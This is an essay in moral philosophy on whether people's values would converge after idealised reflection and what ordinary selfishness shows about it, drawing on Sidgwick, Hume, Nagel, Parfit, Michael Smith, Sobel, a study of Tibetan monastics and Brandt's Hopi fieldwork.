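# Whether human values diverge on reflection, and what ordinary selfishness shows about it

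## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers disagree about whether human values would converge if people could think them through properly. Some hold that most moral disagreement comes from ignorance, confusion and haste, so people who knew the facts and had time to reflect would want much the same kind of world. Others hold that people start from different attachments, and that these differences could remain however much people learned and however well they reasoned. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what could make them true. It also matters to writers on the long-term future, some of whom fear that advanced AI could put a single agent in control of nearly everything. If everyone's values would converge, it matters less who that agent is.

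One argument for pessimism starts from ordinary selfishness. People care far more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers. Learning more and thinking longer would not change this, so even after reflection each person would want a world that favours them. Anyone who gained great power would therefore use it to build a world that suits them and leaves others badly off. Carlsmith sets out much of this reasoning in *An even deeper atheism*, a 2024 essay on how far anyone should trust other people or machines with the future. He allows that selfish aims might fade on reflection, or might saturate, meaning that past some point more resources would add almost nothing to their satisfaction. But he calls these hopes convenient empirical hypotheses that optimists still need to defend. This does not prove the pessimist right, and Carlsmith himself thinks that a great many people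 would do tolerably well with the future.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument combines three claims. The divergence claim is that people would rank possible worlds in importantly different ways after reflection. The harm claim is that if one person had great power, others would be worse off. The evidence claim is that the selfishness people show today is a reason to believe the divergence claim, the harm claim, or both.

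People's values can diverge without causing harm. Some differences are trivial. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, finds it implausible that every rational person would prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and a ruler's preference between the two would not threaten anyone. People with larger differences may still be able to make a deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how a very good future might come about, imagines a society in which most people hold common-sense ethical views and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could shape the Milky Way as it liked and leave the other reachable galaxies to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. This kind of deal requires each group to have something to bargain with.

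Harm can also come from a ruler whose values would match everyone else's after long reflection, because he may not act on those values now. Forethought grants that if people reliably came to see what is good and were moved to pursue it, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of turning out well. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money on somebody else. Forethought doubts that many people would defer to so remote a version of themselves. Carlsmith similarly argues that a balance of power helps people with different values live side by side, because checks, incentives and hard constraints mean they never find out what each would do as dictator.

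"Worse off" can mean that a person's interests suffer or that the world gets worse by her own values. A farmer who loses her house to a reservoir is worse off in the first sense, but she may still prefer the world with the reservoir because it gives a city clean water.

As for the evidence claim, good evidence can point towards something false, so selfish conduct could be a reason to expect divergence even among people who would in fact converge. A wet pavement is likewise a reason to think it rained, even when street-cleaners wet it. Divergence could also exist without selfishness, as it would among Carlsmith's utilitarians, who differ only over which pleasure is best. And selfishness may be much better evidence about harm than about divergence. What a man takes today seems a fair guide to what he would take tomorrow if he had an army, but a much poorer guide to what he would want after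 learning everything relevant and thinking about it for a century.

### Values, desires and conduct

That last contrast depends on separating what people do, what they want and what they value. A desire is whatever someone feels drawn to now, while a value is something they would stand by on a clearer view. A driver may badly want to ram the car that cut in front of him and wish he did not want to. People can also still value something they have no desire to do. In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker on people so tired or low that they see clearly what good they could do but feel no desire to do it.

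Sobel borrows a test from Allan Gibbard for telling tastes from ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but he would be happy to eat it if he came to like it, so his dislike is a matter of taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would enjoy it. Two people with opposite tastes can each approve of the other indulging theirs, but people with opposite ideals cannot always do this, which makes a difference in ideals more serious.

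Conduct is even further removed from values, because it also depends on what people believe, what they stand to lose by acting and who is watching. Agreement in conduct can mislead as much as selfishness can. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which practised polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Someone who saw only the later agreement could easily mistake it for the result of reflection.

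### What idealised reflection involves

If a value is what someone would stand by on a clearer view, we need to define a clearer view. In his contribution to the 1989 symposium, reissued as *Dispositional theories of value* (2009), David Lewis proposed a schematic definition on which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He recognized that this leaves open who "we" are. If "we" means all of humanity, there are values only where people would agree, but if it means whoever is speaking, each person may have their own set of values.

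Idealised reflection is the usual name for the imagined process that supplies the ideal conditions. Sobel lists its standard ingredients, which Smith took over from Bernard Williams and then extended:

- **Information.** The person has no false beliefs and has all the relevant true ones. Someone who supports a charity because it feeds children would drop it on learning that it feeds nobody.
- **Sound deliberation.** The person makes no mistakes about which means serve which ends, and can work out what a vague aim such as "an entertaining evening" would amount to.
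- **Imagination.** The person pictures the options vividly. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why this counts: people are open to criticism if they lack a desire that they would have on vividly imagining its object.
- **Coherence.** The person tries to fit his or her desires into a unified whole that can be justified.
- **A sound state of mind.** Depression and apathy do not distort the result.

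Most accounts also allow a lot of time for reflection. Forethought supposes that future AI could reflect on a person's behalf for the equivalent of millions of years, from many starting points.

Nothing on the list requires the person to reach a particular conclusion, and Sobel stresses that this is important. Anyone could guarantee agreement by refusing to call people rational until they endorsed some approved set of aims, but the guarantee would be worthless because it would settle the question by definition. Convergence is interesting only as a prediction that different people who go through a neutral procedure will end up with the same ranking of possible worlds, or nearly the same. Divergence is the opposite prediction.

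The procedure may not be fully neutral. Coherence requires a person to resolve a conflict between two convictions but does not determine which should give way. Forethought calls such choices free parameters. They include how much weight to give a first intuition against a simple theory, and how far one is willing to move from one's starting point. The outcome may also be path dependent, meaning it varies with the order in which arguments and experiences arrive. A person who reads the Stoics before falling in love may end up with different values from someone who reads them afterward.

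Forethought compares people who agree now to walkers who set out from the same spot and have each gone ten metres. They are bound to be close together, wherever they will be after a hundred miles. The comparison shows that present agreement is weak evidence of convergence, but it cannot show that values will diverge. It assumes that nothing in the landscape draws the walkers to the same valley, and believers in convergence think something does.

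Smith was for a long time a prominent believer in convergence. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he argued that there are reasons for action only if all fully rational people would converge in their desires, and that some confidence in such convergence is warranted. Sobel accepted neither argument. Thirty years later, Smith wrote that his approach to vindicating morality had reached a dead end, and he is now looking for a new one based on the nature of agency. His change of mind removes one argument for convergence but doesn't settle whether fully rational people would converge.

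### Bob and Sally

People would bring different kinds of preferences to reflection. A self-regarding preference refers to its holder, as in "that I be well fed" or "that I be admired". Forethought calls such preferences indexical and gives the example that people care far more about escaping starvation themselves than about sparing humanity at large from it. A partial concern also refers to its holder but extends to people connected to them, as in "that my children do well". An impersonal value, such as wanting less pain in the world no matter who feels it, contains no "I" or "my".

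Carlsmith illustrates pure self-regard with two egoists, Bob and Sally. Bob wants some good for himself, and Sally wants the same good for herself. Both can accept the formula "each should pursue their own good", and Bob can sincerely add that in Sally's place he would want what Sally wants. Sobel distinguishes the senses in which such people converge from those in which they do not. They may agree about what each person has reason to do, and their desires may share a self-referring form, as when two people at a table both want the larger slice of cake for themselves. But they would want the same state of the world only if both wanted the slice to go to the same person.

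In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant mocked the idea that a universal desire for happiness could serve as a universal law. He argued that if everyone pursues private happiness, the result is conflict, because each person's will has a different object. He illustrated this with a remark attributed to Francis I of France about the Emperor Charles V, when both wanted Milan: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also".

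To illustrate how far the conflict goes, suppose that Bob and Sally face four possible worlds, and that an invented score measures how well each person fares in each world.

| World | Bob's score | Sally's score | Bob's ranking | Sally's ranking | Ranking by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob takes nearly everything | 9 | 1 | 1st | 3rd | joint 2nd |
| Sally takes nearly everything | 1 | 9 | 3rd | 1st | joint 2nd |
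| They cooperate and share | 6 | 6 | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| The air becomes unbreathable | 0 | 0 | 4th | 4th | 4th |

Bob and Sally have opposite preferences about who should take nearly everything, but both rank the poisoned world last and both find sharing acceptable. If they were only dividing a fixed stock, their preferences would be completely opposed, since every unit Bob gained would be a unit Sally lost.

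If Bob and Sally care about each other, their rankings can stay completely opposed even as the loss, by each person's own standard, becomes small. Let *w* be the weight Bob puts on others, so that he counts a unit for Sally as *w* units for himself. If they divide ten units and Bob keeps *x*, he scores the result at *x* + *w*(10 − *x*). For any *w* below 1, that score rises with *x*, so a Bob who cares nine-tenths as much about Sally as about himself still ranks every division by how much he gets. But losing all ten units to Sally costs him only one point, while it costs an egoist ten.

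That arithmetic treats every unit as equally valuable. If each further unit adds less value than the one before, even moderate concern for Sally will lead Bob to leave her some, and both of them will then prefer some unequal splits to Bob taking everything.

Reflection may seem bound to reform an egoist, but partial concern for the people we love is harder to dismiss as a mistake. Daniel Nolan, in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes David Lewis's view that our moral aims are of course egocentric, and that a very universalistic ethics is "a betrayal of our particular affections". Lewis had thought about the matter as carefully as most people ever will. If he was right, two devoted parents could reflect perfectly and still each want the last place in a lifeboat for their own child.

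### Three senses of overlap

People who argue about whether human values "overlap" may mean any of three things. The first is that people want the same means. Everyone wants breathable air, and nearly everyone wants health and money, whatever their ends. Using decision theory, Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their existing desires. Agents with no common aims can therefore behave somewhat alike, which makes shared means poor evidence of shared ends. Wanting the same means can also cause war when, unlike air, they can't be shared, as when two kings both want Milan.

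Overlap can also mean that people care about each other. Such people can still rank outcomes in opposite orders, even when nobody is selfish. If a lifeboat has one place left, a mother and her grown son may each insist that the other take it.

In the most demanding sense, overlap means ranking whole worlds the same way. People can do that without liking each other, as when two conservationists who loathe each other agree about every forest on Earth.

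People in this debate often shift from one sense to another. Some optimists start from the wide agreement on health, wealth and autonomy and conclude that humans basically share the same values. Forethought answers that these goods serve many different purposes, and that the agreement will probably weaken once people have plenty of them and turn to what they want for its own sake. Pessimists can make the opposite shift, from "their rankings differ from mine" to "they care nothing for me". Both ideas appear in the discussion that followed *An even deeper atheism*. Carlsmith had written about a world where agents entirely indifferent to your welfare hold roughly all the power. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, accepted that such a world would probably treat you poorly, but he objected to what he took to be a stronger underlying claim, that adding powerful agents who do not share your values is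 bad for you. He described the essay as holding that humans have "non-overlapping utility functions", where a utility function gives every possible world a numerical score. The phrase could mean that no two people's scores match exactly, which is very likely true. It could also mean that people's scores have nothing in common, which is false because Bob and Sally are both horrified by unbreathable air.

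## Whether a rational egoist can be argued out of self-interest

Suppose Bob, the egoist, has a mild headache and the last painkiller in the house. Sally is in the next room with a migraine, and he knows the pill would do her ten times as much good. He takes it himself and explains that his headache is the one he feels.

Bob has his facts right and his aims are consistent. If an argument could still show that his selfishness is irrational, idealised reflection would remove it, because such reflection corrects mistakes in reasoning. A familiar source of divergence would then disappear. If no argument could show this, reflection may leave selfish people selfish, and the hope that their values would converge has to depend on something other than logic, such as sympathy.

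### Sidgwick's dualism and Hume's finger

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who would have liked to persuade people like Bob, gave the classic account of why they are so hard to persuade. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907, first published in 1874), he held that a few moral principles are self-evident to anyone who considers them carefully. One is that, from what he called the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's.

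Whether this principle can move an egoist depends on how he states his position. Suppose Bob says that his relief is simply good, so that the world is better for containing it. If asked what is special about his relief, he can only answer that it is his, which makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. Sally's relief must be good too, and since the pill would give her more relief, he should give it to her. But Bob can instead claim only that his own relief is the ultimate end for him. Book IV of the *Methods of Ethics* concedes that there seems "no opening for any line of reasoning" that would lead him from this claim to utilitarianism. Nobody can prove that the difference between his happiness and Sally's is not all-important for him.

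Sidgwick also thought the egoist was partly right. In the concluding chapter of the *Methods of Ethics* he calls the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and says that each of us is concerned with the quality of our own existence in a way that we are not concerned with other people's. He was left with two principles, universal benevolence and rational self-interest, which both seemed reasonable. Neither overrode the other, a problem he called the dualism of practical reason. The two principles would require the same actions if God rewarded duty, or if people sympathised with one another so strongly that the happiness of others made up most of their own. Sidgwick doubted that sympathy could reconcile them, because it is strongest towards family and friends and so can lead a person away from the general good as easily as towards it.

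G. E. Moore, a former student of Sidgwick's, thought the egoist's way out was confused. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he complained that Sidgwick never defined phrases such as "for him all-important". Moore held that nothing can be good for Bob alone. If it is good that Bob's headache stops, it is good without qualification, and everyone has a reason to want it. But Bob can supply the missing definition by saying that an end is rational for him if he would still pursue it with full information and after sound deliberation. Sally could check whether that is true of him, and she could agree that he has a reason to keep the pill while she has a reason to take it from him.

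More than a century before Sidgwick, David Hume denied that reason could settle such questions. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he argued that reason deals with truth and falsehood, and that a desire can't be false because it doesn't represent anything as true. A desire can be unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it depends on a false belief about what exists or which means will work. He therefore wrote that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". In the next sentence, which is quoted less often, he says it is equally consistent with reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger slight unease. On Hume's view self-interest is no more rational than generosity, so Bob can't claim that prudence is rational while kindness is sentimental.

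Hume thought that nearly everyone feels some sympathy and that morality grows out of it. He wasn't predicting that people would diverge. If Bob sees Sally's face and gives her half the pill, his preferences have moved closer to hers, though nobody has refuted him.

Sidgwick had also noticed a weak point in the egoist's position. If it is fair to ask why I should give up my happiness for someone else's greater happiness, it is also fair to ask why I should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Bob doesn't feel tomorrow's headache today any more than he feels Sally's migraine. He needs to explain why he cares as much about his future pain as his present pain, but less about Sally's. Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit both built arguments on this comparison.

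### Nagel on other people's reality

Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts from prudence, which Bob accepts, and argues that what justifies prudence also justifies altruism.

1. Bob will be in Italy in six weeks and will need to speak Italian. He has a reason to start learning it now, even if he feels no desire to.
2. This is because a reason he will have later already counts. If he ignored it, he would be treating the present as specially real, when it is only one time among many.
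3. Bob is also only one person among many, all equally real. He must be able to think of himself from the outside, as one of the two people in the house.
4. When Bob judges "I have a reason to stop this headache", accepting the judgement gives him some motivation to act. If he truly sees himself as one person among others, he can make the same judgement from the outside, about "that man with the headache", and it should carry the same motivation.
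5. It can do that only if the headache gives anyone a reason to stop it. Sally's migraine must then give Bob a reason too.

Ordinary resentment makes the conclusion more attractive. If Sally were standing on Bob's hand and didn't move when he pointed it out, he would probably think she had a reason to move, not just that he wanted her to. He would be treating his pain as a reason for her, so he would have to explain why her pain isn't a reason for him.

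Bob's best reply is to accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. He can describe the house completely from the outside. It contains two people, equally real and both in pain, and each has a reason to relieve their own pain. This description doesn't motivate him until he knows which of the two he is, just as a walker can't use a map to choose her way until she knows where she is on it. Nagel thought that anyone who reasons like this is a kind of practical solipsist, who doesn't fully accept that other people are real. But Bob doesn't doubt that Sally is real, and a torturer doesn't doubt that his victim is. As for resentment, Bob can hate having his hand stood on, and threaten whoever does it, without thinking that she has overlooked a reason.

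Nagel later gave up the claim that every reason must be a reason for everyone. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he allowed that some reasons belong to particular people because of their own projects and attachments, but he still thought that pain is bad no matter who feels it. His argument will persuade someone who already shares this belief, but Bob does not.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

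Nagel assumed that prudence was secure and tried to extend it. Parfit attacked it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that the self-interest theory, on which each person should pursue their own long-term interest, occupies an unstable position between two opposing views. A moralist thinks Bob should be impartial between people as well as between times. Someone who lives for the moment thinks Bob should do whatever he most wants now. If Bob asks the moralist why he should care about pain that isn't his, the other opponent can ask Bob why he should care about pain that isn't happening now.

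He then questioned the boundary around the self. Suppose surgeons divide Bob's brain and transplant each half into a new body, and both patients wake up with Bob's memories, character and plans. They are two people, so they can't both be Bob, and neither has a better claim to be him. Bob therefore seems to be neither of them. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, Bob would have regarded that patient as himself and been content. His relation to each patient is just as good when both survive, so it would be strange to count that outcome as death.

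Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through memory, intention and character, rather than identity. This connection comes in degrees. Bob has far more of it to the man he will be tomorrow than to the man he will be at eighty. No further fact, such as a soul, makes the old man's pain wholly Bob's own. If that is right, the distinction between persons that Sidgwick called fundamental is less deep than it seems. Parfit wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his view. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.

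But Bob's concern could shrink instead of spreading to other people. If it followed the connections exactly, he might care fully about himself tomorrow, half as much about himself in twenty years and a tenth as much about himself at eighty. He might then take up smoking, since most of the harm would come later. He has no such connections to Sally, so she gains nothing from the change. To conclude that he should help her, he would also have to accept that pain matters even where there are no connections, which an egoist denies. Mark Johnston replied differently, arguing that self-concern never depended on a theory of the self. A father who learns that his daughter is made only of particles doesn't love her any less, and Bob may care about himself in the same way.

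Parfit's argument is most damaging to an egoist who defends his prudence by pointing to a deep fact about who he is. An egoist who says he just cares about his own future can accept everything Parfit says about identity and remain an egoist. But people may not react as Bob does. Parfit's own reaction suggests that people who stop believing in a lasting self would fear death less and care more about others.

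### Smith's convergence and Sobel's reply

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that the idea of a reason itself requires convergence. He started from the premise, which Bob can accept, that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational. He then argued that these reasons cannot vary with the desires each person happens to have. When Sally says there is a reason to give up the pill and Bob says there isn't, they seem to contradict each other. If Bob meant only "reason for Bob" and Sally meant only "reason for Sally", there would be no contradiction. Smith also thought that if Bob's rational desires depended on those he began with, they would depend on an accident, and that an arbitrary desire could not justify anything. He concluded that if there are reasons at all, an agent who ends up with different desires must have made a mistake.

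Sobel answers that Bob and Sally can be talking about the same thing even if reasons vary from person to person. If they argue about whether Bob has a reason to stop drinking, one of them may be wrong, because there is a fact about what Bob would want if he deliberated well, just as there is a fact about what red wine does to his body. Sobel also sees nothing wrong with arbitrariness. A preference for chocolate over vanilla is arbitrary but still a good reason to order chocolate. He adds that if Smith were right and rational agents turned out not to converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain, which he finds hard to take seriously.

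Smith also took the tendency of moral arguments to produce agreement as evidence that people would converge. In a passage that Sobel quotes, he explained this tendency by our convergence on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", meaning truths that people can know by reflection alone. He described the mechanism again in 2024, writing that argument changes people's beliefs about what is desirable, and that a coherent person's desires change to fit those beliefs.

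Sobel doubts that past agreement came about in this way. Much of it rested on errors of fact and logic, or on speakers who were persuasive for reasons other than the quality of their arguments. Audiences were often in a poor position to object, or already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary and education. Much of the agreement also relied on religious authority, which Smith did not expect informed people to keep accepting. Better evidence would be a series of cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree, but Sobel points out that Smith has not supplied one.

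Even that might not be enough for Smith, whose thesis covers every possible rational agent. Sobel remarks that if only actual people counted, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters. But the question of whether human values converge concerns only one species, whose members share much of their biology and many of their needs. These similarities could lead people to converge even if some possible alien would not, so Sobel's objections count more against Smith's theory of reasons than against the hope of convergence among humans.

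The blog post *Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by arguing that we have as much reason to expect convergence among maximally coherent sets of desires as among maximally coherent sets of beliefs about what is true a priori. This seems to overstate the reason to expect desires to converge. When two mathematicians disagree about whether a theorem is true, at least one of them has a false belief, which a proof might expose, but two people can want different things without either having a false belief. Smith acknowledges that it is hard to say what would rule out arbitrary desires in the way that truth rules out arbitrary beliefs.

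Smith's notion of convergence allows desires to refer to the people who hold them. Bob and Sally could therefore converge in his sense by each wanting only their own pleasure, and still fight over the pill. So Smith also needed to show that rational agents would converge on something better than egoism.

Gilbert Harman had raised this kind of worry with the example of a successful criminal who lives well by harming others and seems to have no reason to stop. Smith answered in 1994 that such a man is intellectually arrogant, because he sticks to his own opinion about what he has reason to do and gives no weight to anyone else's. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this answer is inadequate, because Smith's condition for an act to be right requires a full convergence of desires. A modest criminal is easy to imagine. He has listened to everybody, seriously considered that he might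 be wrong, and still wants the money. Smith now concedes that he could not say what intellectual arrogance was without first assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

### The coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined a worse character than the criminal, an ideally coherent Caligula who has true beliefs and perfectly consistent aims, and who wants other people to suffer. The usual steps of idealised reflection don't seem to change what he wants. He already knows how much his victims suffer, and imagining it vividly would only add to his enjoyment. Making his desires more unified would not help either, because they already fit together.

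Caligula is also a different kind of threat from Bob. Bob puts no weight on others, so he will leave Sally alone once he has what he wants. Caligula puts negative weight on others, so Sally's comfort would still count as a loss to him however rich he became.

Sharon Street defends a view, descended from Hume's, that what a person has reason to do depends on the values he or she happens to start with. She accepts that Caligula could therefore have most reason to torture people. Her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* discusses him alongside Hume's man with the scratched finger and a character of Parfit's who does not mind any pain on a future Tuesday. She argues that we tend to picture such characters as ordinary people, who would have to be confused to live like that, and that a coherent one would be much stranger than we suppose. According to a reader's comment on the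 philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply is to separate moral reasons from reasons overall. She could then call Caligula's conduct monstrous and say that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, while denying that he has made any mistake.

Many philosophers think that any theory with this result must be false. A moral realist, who believes in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, can say that Caligula is not fully informed after all, because he does not know the moral fact that suffering is bad. But convergence would also require him to care about this fact once he learned it, and he might agree that suffering is bad and like it for that reason.

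The ideally coherent Caligula is imaginary, so his case isn't evidence of how many people would end up like him. Real psychopaths are bad examples of ideal coherence because they are often impulsive and poor at planning. If such a Caligula is possible, consistency and full information do not guarantee kindness, but nearly all people might still be kind on reflection because of human nature.

### Smith's second attempt

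Smith gave up his original argument because he could not say who counts as an ideal reasoner. He illustrates the problem with two thinly disguised philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Shinger is a utilitarian, while Shcanlon thinks that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. Each examines the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that seem good to him. Both end up coherent but still want different things. To say that one of them reasoned from bad premises, Smith would need to know what is really desirable, but he was supposed to learn that from the convergence of ideal reasoners.

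Smith's new argument uses no moral premises. He borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing have their own standard of goodness. Anyone who knows what a parasite is knows that a good one feeds successfully off its host. Smith thinks the same is true of agents. An agent is a being that can find out about the world and realise its desires in it, so an ideal agent can do both in whatever circumstances it might face, without depending on luck.

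In pursuing what he wants now, an agent may damage his ability to get what he wants later, and other people may also interfere with him. An agent who has only the desires he happened to start with escapes their interference if their desires fit with his, if he is powerful enough to dominate them, or if they cannot reach him. Smith considers all three protections fragile because slightly different circumstances would remove them. Agents would be more secure if they all wanted to help everyone have the capacities that agency requires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities. Smith concludes that every ideal agent must have these two desires, and that a person who lacks them is open to criticism whatever else he wants.

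Michael Bukoski criticized an earlier version of Smith's argument in 2016. Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* sets out his objections and tries to answer three of them, though she is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds in the end.

Bukoski first objects that "ideal agent" can mean either an excellent example of an agent or the fully rational adviser whose desires determine what we have reason to do, and that the first need not be the second. Lindeman replies that the adviser must have good judgement that doesn't depend on luck, and therefore needs any desire that protects his ability to think.

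The next objection, about robustness, is that a good agent need not preserve itself, since a good missile destroys itself when it hits its target. Lindeman answers that an agent's job, unlike a missile's, has no end point. Nobody finishes being a good neighbour or caring for a friend, so an agent's capacities have to last as long as possible.

Bob would be most interested in the objection to Smith's comparison between other people and one's future self. Bukoski argues that Smith treats the two alike without showing that the differences between them don't matter. Lindeman thinks Smith can do without the comparison, because agents depend on one another. Bob may one day need help from Sally or someone else, and he can't know in advance from whom. Only a desire to help everyone would guarantee that he never undermines his own future by neglecting the wrong person.

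Bob can agree that he may need other people but treat helping them as insurance. He will help Sally in proportion to the chance that she will be useful to him, and ignore the many people who almost certainly never will be. Lindeman recognises this worry and replies that an ideal agent must have whatever it could possibly need, however unlikely the need. Bob has no obvious motive for accepting this very demanding standard. Lindeman also mentions in a note that by helping someone I may strengthen a person who will later get in my way. A cautious egoist would think of this at once, and she says Smith has to explain why it doesn't count against helping.

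David Enoch has a more general objection to theories of this type. Even if an agent by definition has certain aims, Bob can say that he would rather be a "shmagent", which is very much like an agent but lacks those aims. Enoch critically examines Smith's version in *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats and Holy Grails*, and Lindeman quotes him as asking why we should care about the function of agency. She answers that Smith does not have to make anyone care, only to explain why certain reasons apply to everyone. This may be a fair defence of a theory of reasons, but it does not help change Bob's mind.

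Even if the new argument works, it shows much less convergence than Smith once hoped for. Smith says that we have reasons to help others, to not interfere with them, and otherwise to do whatever we want. He admits that the argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons extremely vague, and suggests that social rules could make them more precise. Two ideal agents could therefore both want Sally to keep her capacities, and neither would rob her, but they might disagree about how much of their own comfort to give up for her. They could also have entirely different ambitions, which Smith now welcomes because it leaves each person free to decide how to live.

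### Monks who deny the self

Researchers can test Parfit's prediction on people who have spent years learning that there is no lasting self. Parfit noted that the Buddha held a view much like his own. Buddhist philosophers have long taught that the illusion of a self causes both selfishness and the fear of death, and that seeing through it lessens both. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns at monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans, most of them either Christian or not religious. They expected the monastics to be the least afraid of death and the most generous.

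They first asked 520 participants how much they expected to resemble their present selves in a week, a year and five years, in such things as personality, values and goals. On a scale from 0, "completely different", to 100, "exactly the same", the Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1. The other three groups averaged between 49 and 57. Every monastic answered 0 for five years ahead. The monastics also rejected the idea of an unchanging core self more firmly than any other group, and 95 per cent of them said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the thought of death.

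The researchers then asked 1,585 people what frightened them about the prospect of dying within a year. Four of the questionnaire's items concerned the destruction of the self. On a scale where 7 is the greatest fear, the monastics, who said there was no self, averaged 5.74 on these items, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Thirty Buddhist scholars, answering as they thought a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23. The monastics' greater fear was specific to the destruction of the self, since they did not fear death in general more than most other groups did, and they believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups.

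The test of generosity resembles Bob's choice about the painkiller, with higher stakes. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and had one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. If they did not take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease, whom they would never meet. They chose ten times, and the extra life the stranger would gain ranged from a month or less to more than five years. Nichols and colleagues gave this task to 701 Americans, 240 Hindus and 240 monastics, and counted the people who kept the medicine every time.

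| Group | Kept the medicine in all ten choices |
|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 72.1% |
| Hindus | 34.3% |
| Non-religious Americans | 31.2% |
| Christian Americans | 25.7% |

Nearly three-quarters of the monastics preferred six months of life for themselves to more than five years for a stranger. If every month of life counts equally, they gave the stranger's interests less than a tenth of the weight they gave their own. The true weight could be even lower, because the task did not offer the stranger any more time than that.

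The choices were hypothetical, and people facing death might choose differently. Nichols and colleagues consider whether the monastics were simply more honest, but they see no good reason to think that all the other groups were less so. They also consider whether the monastics thought their own lives would do more good than a random stranger's, which would make keeping the medicine less selfish than it looks. The study cannot rule this out. The researchers also did not give the task to lay Buddhists, so the result may be partly due to monastic life in exile rather than the doctrine. By contrast, in 2013 Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols reported experiments in which people who expected to change more over time gave more to others.

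Nichols and colleagues favour the explanation that the monastics reject the self in theory but still feel that they have one. When people remember an event from the inside, it seems to have happened to them, whatever they believe about persons. Nichols and colleagues cite the autobiography of Milarepa, a revered Tibetan teacher, who describes his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones and seems to regard the experience as his own. The monastics may even be worse off than Christians and Hindus in one respect, because they still feel attached to a self in this life but do not believe in a soul that could carry it into the next.

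If this is right, the study counts against the hope that accepting Parfit's conclusion is enough to make people less selfish. Studies of whether ethics classes improve conduct test a similar hope about moral argument. The study doesn't show that Parfit was wrong about personal identity, or about how people ought to respond to it. It also doesn't show how the monastics would respond after idealised reflection, because a person who denies the self and dreads its destruction still has a conflict to resolve, either by losing the fear or by giving up the doctrine. According to Buddhist tradition, they would lose the fear, but only after prolonged meditation, because philosophical reflection alone cannot dislodge the instinctive sense of self. None of the participants were long-term meditators.

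## What happens when people are given facts and time to think

Nobody has observed idealised reflection, because no one has all the relevant facts and even people who think about ethics for a living get only a few decades. Researchers have studied smaller versions of it, such as voters who spend a weekend hearing both sides or philosophers who spend a career doing so. These cases can't show where reflection would end, but they can show how people's views start to change when they learn more and think longer, and sometimes why.

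### Disagreement that survives the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to know whether people would still disagree about morality if they agreed about everything else. Anthropologists had described many startling customs but seldom recorded whether unusual beliefs lay behind them. For example, people who kill their parents before old age sets in, because they think everyone keeps the same body in the next life, may love their parents as much as anybody does. Brandt therefore did his own fieldwork with the Hopi of the American Southwest, which he published in 1954 as *Hopi Ethics*.

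*Moral Psychology*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues, retells Brandt's best-known example. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long, and one informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt expected most white Americans to object, so he looked for a factual belief behind the difference. His informants did not doubt that animals feel pain, and they did not think that animals are rewarded in an afterlife for suffering. He found no other belief that could explain the difference, and concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

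Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1997 that every practice takes its meaning from the culture around it, so an outsider can't be certain that people who seem to disagree are judging the same thing. Doris and colleagues answer that careful interviews can often establish what people mean. If interviews can't do this, optimists face the same problem, because fieldwork couldn't show that cultures fundamentally agree either.

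This seems a fair answer, but Brandt's case has another weakness. He checked his informants for false beliefs, but idealised reflection requires more than having none. Someone can know that a bird feels pain without ever having pictured that pain vividly, or asked whether his attitude to birds fits his attitude to dogs. This is also true of Americans who were shocked by the Hopi children but eat chicken themselves. Brandt did not ask anyone to reflect, so he showed only that people who agree on the facts may still disagree in their values.

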